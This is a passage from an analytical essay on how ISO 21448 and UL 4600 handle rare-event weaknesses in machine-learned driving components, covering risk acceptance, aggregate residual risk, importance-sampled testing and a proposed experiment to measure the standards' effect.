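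The standards can correct the neglect of rare events when a team finds a weakness and judges the risk unreasonable. If the team judges the risk acceptable, the standards might only record the weakness, and a weakness that nobody finds goes unrecorded. Whether the standards correct a known weakness therefore depends largely on what counts as a good reason for accepting the risk.

### Rarity as a ground for acceptance

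In an example from an annex to ISO's 2019 text, a radar brakes for beverage cans. The team accepts the radar's reaction to a moving can, which stays in Area 2 (known and hazardous), because it assumes the reaction will very rarely occur.

Besides relying on rarity, the team has already made the braking less dangerous and goes on to an endurance run that represents the target market. However, "very low" is an assumption without a number, so nobody can compare the risk with a limit or add it to other risks the team has accepted.

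Estimating how many injuries unnecessary braking causes could change a manufacturer's decision about whether to fix it. Suppose a car meets a moving can once per million kilometres and brakes every time, a vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, and 1% of those cases lead to an injury. That is one injury per billion kilometres, which hardly any driver would notice. But a million cars that each travel 15,000 km a year would cause 15 injuries a year. If a software change could prevent these at little cost, a manufacturer following the ALARP principle would have to make it.

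Another annex of the 2019 text partly guards against treating such an acceptance as final. It describes the tolerable rate of false alarms as a theoretical objective that helps decide whether to release the product. If a false alarm occurs after release, the decision on countermeasures "requires another consideration", even if the system has met its target.

The 2022 rule on specific road users would probably not exclude the can, because the danger falls on whoever happens to be driving behind. The rule would matter much more for a component that often fails to recognise wheelchair users, who would face the danger at every encounter. Frequency-weighted training does not distinguish a rare event that spreads a small risk over everyone from a failure on a rare group that concentrates a large risk on a few people. The 2022 rule can distinguish them if the team measures the group separately.

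### Many small risks

A manufacturer that accepts rare dangers one at a time can end up accepting a large total risk. Suppose it sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ harms per hour and its cars have 10,000 weaknesses, each triggered by a different rare condition and each causing 10⁻¹⁰ harms per hour. Each weakness looks negligible because it uses only a thousandth of the limit, but together they cause 10⁻⁶ harms per hour, ten times the limit.

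In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, each weakness would cause harm about once in 25 years. All 10,000 weaknesses together would cause harm about 400 times a year, but the limit is 40. Fixing the first 100 would reduce the total by only 1%, and the manufacturer would have to fix 9,000 to reach the limit.

A manufacturer could meet a limit on total risk while leaving 1,000 of these weaknesses unfixed, and it could choose the ones that are hardest to fix. If it instead ignores every weakness whose risk is below a thousandth of the limit, it can ignore any number of them. Whether a weakness is ignored also depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines it. A single weakness in handling falling loads that causes harm at 10⁻⁶ per hour would clearly be unacceptable. But if the manufacturer split it into 10,000 combinations of object, size and speed, it could disappear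 from the list of problems without any change to the car.

The standards favour a limit on total residual risk but do not fully ensure one. ISO's 2019 text allows the comparison with existing systems to cover the overall residual risk from all hazards. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the ultimate goal in the 2022 edition is an argument that the residual risk caused by hazardous scenarios is sufficiently low, which most naturally means the risk from all of them together. Under the 2022 definitions, a single acceptance criterion may need more than one validation target.

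The quantitative guidance is weaker on this point. Putze and colleagues criticise the worked example in the 2022 annex of ISO 21448 for leaving out the sum over several hazardous behaviours. Betschinske and colleagues' model of the process, which is based on the standard, repeats every step after the hazard analysis separately for each hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer could follow either the example or the model without ever adding up the results. UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle but does not make this mandatory.

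As a simple precaution, the team could keep a running total of the risks it accepts. Each time it accepted a failure, such as braking for a can, it would add an estimated harm rate with an upper bound. The total would have to stay within a fixed share of the limit, leaving the rest for dangers that nobody has identified. Road testing could check the total, because the results would include harm from any cause. But showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without harm, so the manufacturer would still depend on the estimates.

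### Representative tests and difficult tests

Finding these weaknesses requires many difficult test cases, but estimating the total risk requires a realistic mix. Clause 11.3 of ISO's 2019 text calls for both. The team should justify that its test inputs represent either the general operating environment or a specific use case or scenario. In an image-recognition example, the team then includes the scenarios to which the algorithm is most sensitive, "with a distribution emphasizing the challenging scenarios and representing their statistical relevance".

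A single set of clips cannot literally both match the road and emphasise falling loads, because a set that matches the road contains only one falling load in 10,000 clips. The team can reconcile the two aims through importance sampling, which means choosing difficult clips and correcting for that choice afterwards.

Suppose a test of 10,000 clips includes 1,000 of falling loads, and a component fails on 500 of these. Falling loads are 1,000 times as common in this test as on the road, so each failure counts as a thousandth of an error. The 500 failures count as 0.5 errors per 10,000 clips. A representative test would give the same result on average, but this estimate is much more precise because it is based on 500 failures instead of one or none.

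Reweighting can also hide the weakness that the test found. It brings the component's overall error back to about 0.11%, and falling loads again account for only a small part of that. A team that reports this figure should also report the 50% error rate on falling loads and the expected harm, 98% of which comes from falling loads.

The 2022 edition states the two aims in different places. Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise its Clause 11.1 as requiring that the verification and validation activities as a whole cover the possible scenario space representatively. Clause 9.1 also requires the strategy to consider sufficient coverage of the relevant scenarios. Guidance elsewhere allows more emphasis on difficult cases. Betschinske and colleagues report that a team may choose routes by how critical they are and leave out conditions in which the system is inactive. According to its contents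 list, ISO's 2021 draft puts the advice on sampling scenarios in an informative annex.

Because the binding requirement applies to the test activities as a whole, a team can drive a representative route to estimate the total risk and run a separate set of difficult cases to find weaknesses. This works better than using a single distribution for every test. But "representatively" could mean either in proportion to frequency or with every relevant kind of scenario included. A team that adopts the first meaning and runs few difficult tests will under-test the same rare scenarios that its training data underrepresents.

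Research on driving data supports the separate search. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of traffic filmed by drones at intersections with traffic lights, notes that most recorded driving is safe and lawful, so critical interactions are extremely sparse. It cites earlier studies in which targeted sampling was essential for exposing rare events. It also says that mainstream datasets lack detailed labels for triggering conditions. Without such labels, a team with a million clips may not know that 100 of them show falling loads, so it cannot select those clips for a test or correct for having selected them.

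Birkemeyer and colleagues suggest using mutation testing to check whether a team's tests emphasise rare cases enough. In mutation testing, engineers deliberately put faults into a system and count how many the tests detect. For a learned component, engineers could remove all examples of falling loads from the training data, retrain the component and run the usual tests. If the retrained component passes, the tests would probably also miss a natural gap of the same kind. Engineers can only remove conditions they know about, but by removing many different ones they can estimate how often the tests miss a gap of a given rarity.

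### Evidence on the standards' effect

No published study appears to compare how well vehicles or components handle rare cases before and after a team applies ISO 21448 or UL 4600. The closest work covers only parts of the question. *What's Really Different with AI?* derives a data requirement but does not measure a retrained component, and *When and How Severely* measures a planner without changing it. The review by Birkemeyer and colleagues assesses methods for generating scenarios, but not their effect on a vehicle. Recalls show that companies change their software after failures, but regulators may have influenced those changes more than the standards did.

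Comparing the crash records of companies that do and don't follow the standards would not show whether the standards correct frequency-weighted training either. Companies adopt the standards largely by choice, and those that do may already have been more careful. Rare failures also cause too few crashes for a reliable comparison.

A more informative approach would be an experiment in which ten teams receive the same component, training data and budget. Five teams, chosen at random, would follow ISO 21448 and build a safety case under UL 4600. The other five would spend the money on more ordinary data and training, because otherwise any difference between the groups could reflect the first group's extra effort rather than the standards. Using a published component, such as the SMIRK pedestrian braking system, would keep the cost manageable.

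Outsiders would prepare a test of rare conditions in advance and keep it secret from all ten teams, five of which would use the standards. To distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one with reasonable reliability, they would need about 430 independent clips per condition for each version they compare. They would measure both the component's errors and the expected harm from the complete vehicle, because a team might reduce harm by lowering the car's speed without changing the network. If the standards had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that every team using them would do better than every team not using them.

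The test should contain conditions that the five teams listed in their analyses and conditions that none of them listed. Fewer errors on both kinds would be strong evidence that the standards correct frequency-weighted training. Fewer errors on only the listed conditions would suggest that the standards correct only what a team has already thought of. If the errors stayed the same but the expected harm fell, the reduction would come from restrictions on the vehicle. If neither changed, the five teams would have produced only a better record of the same weaknesses.

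A company could run a cheaper version of this test on its own releases. It would evaluate two components on the same hidden clips, before and after one of them goes through the standards' process. Suppose the error rate on falling loads drops from 50% to 20% in that component and from 50% to 35% in the other, which has only received more data. The process would then account for about 15 percentage points of the improvement, if the two components would otherwise have improved equally.
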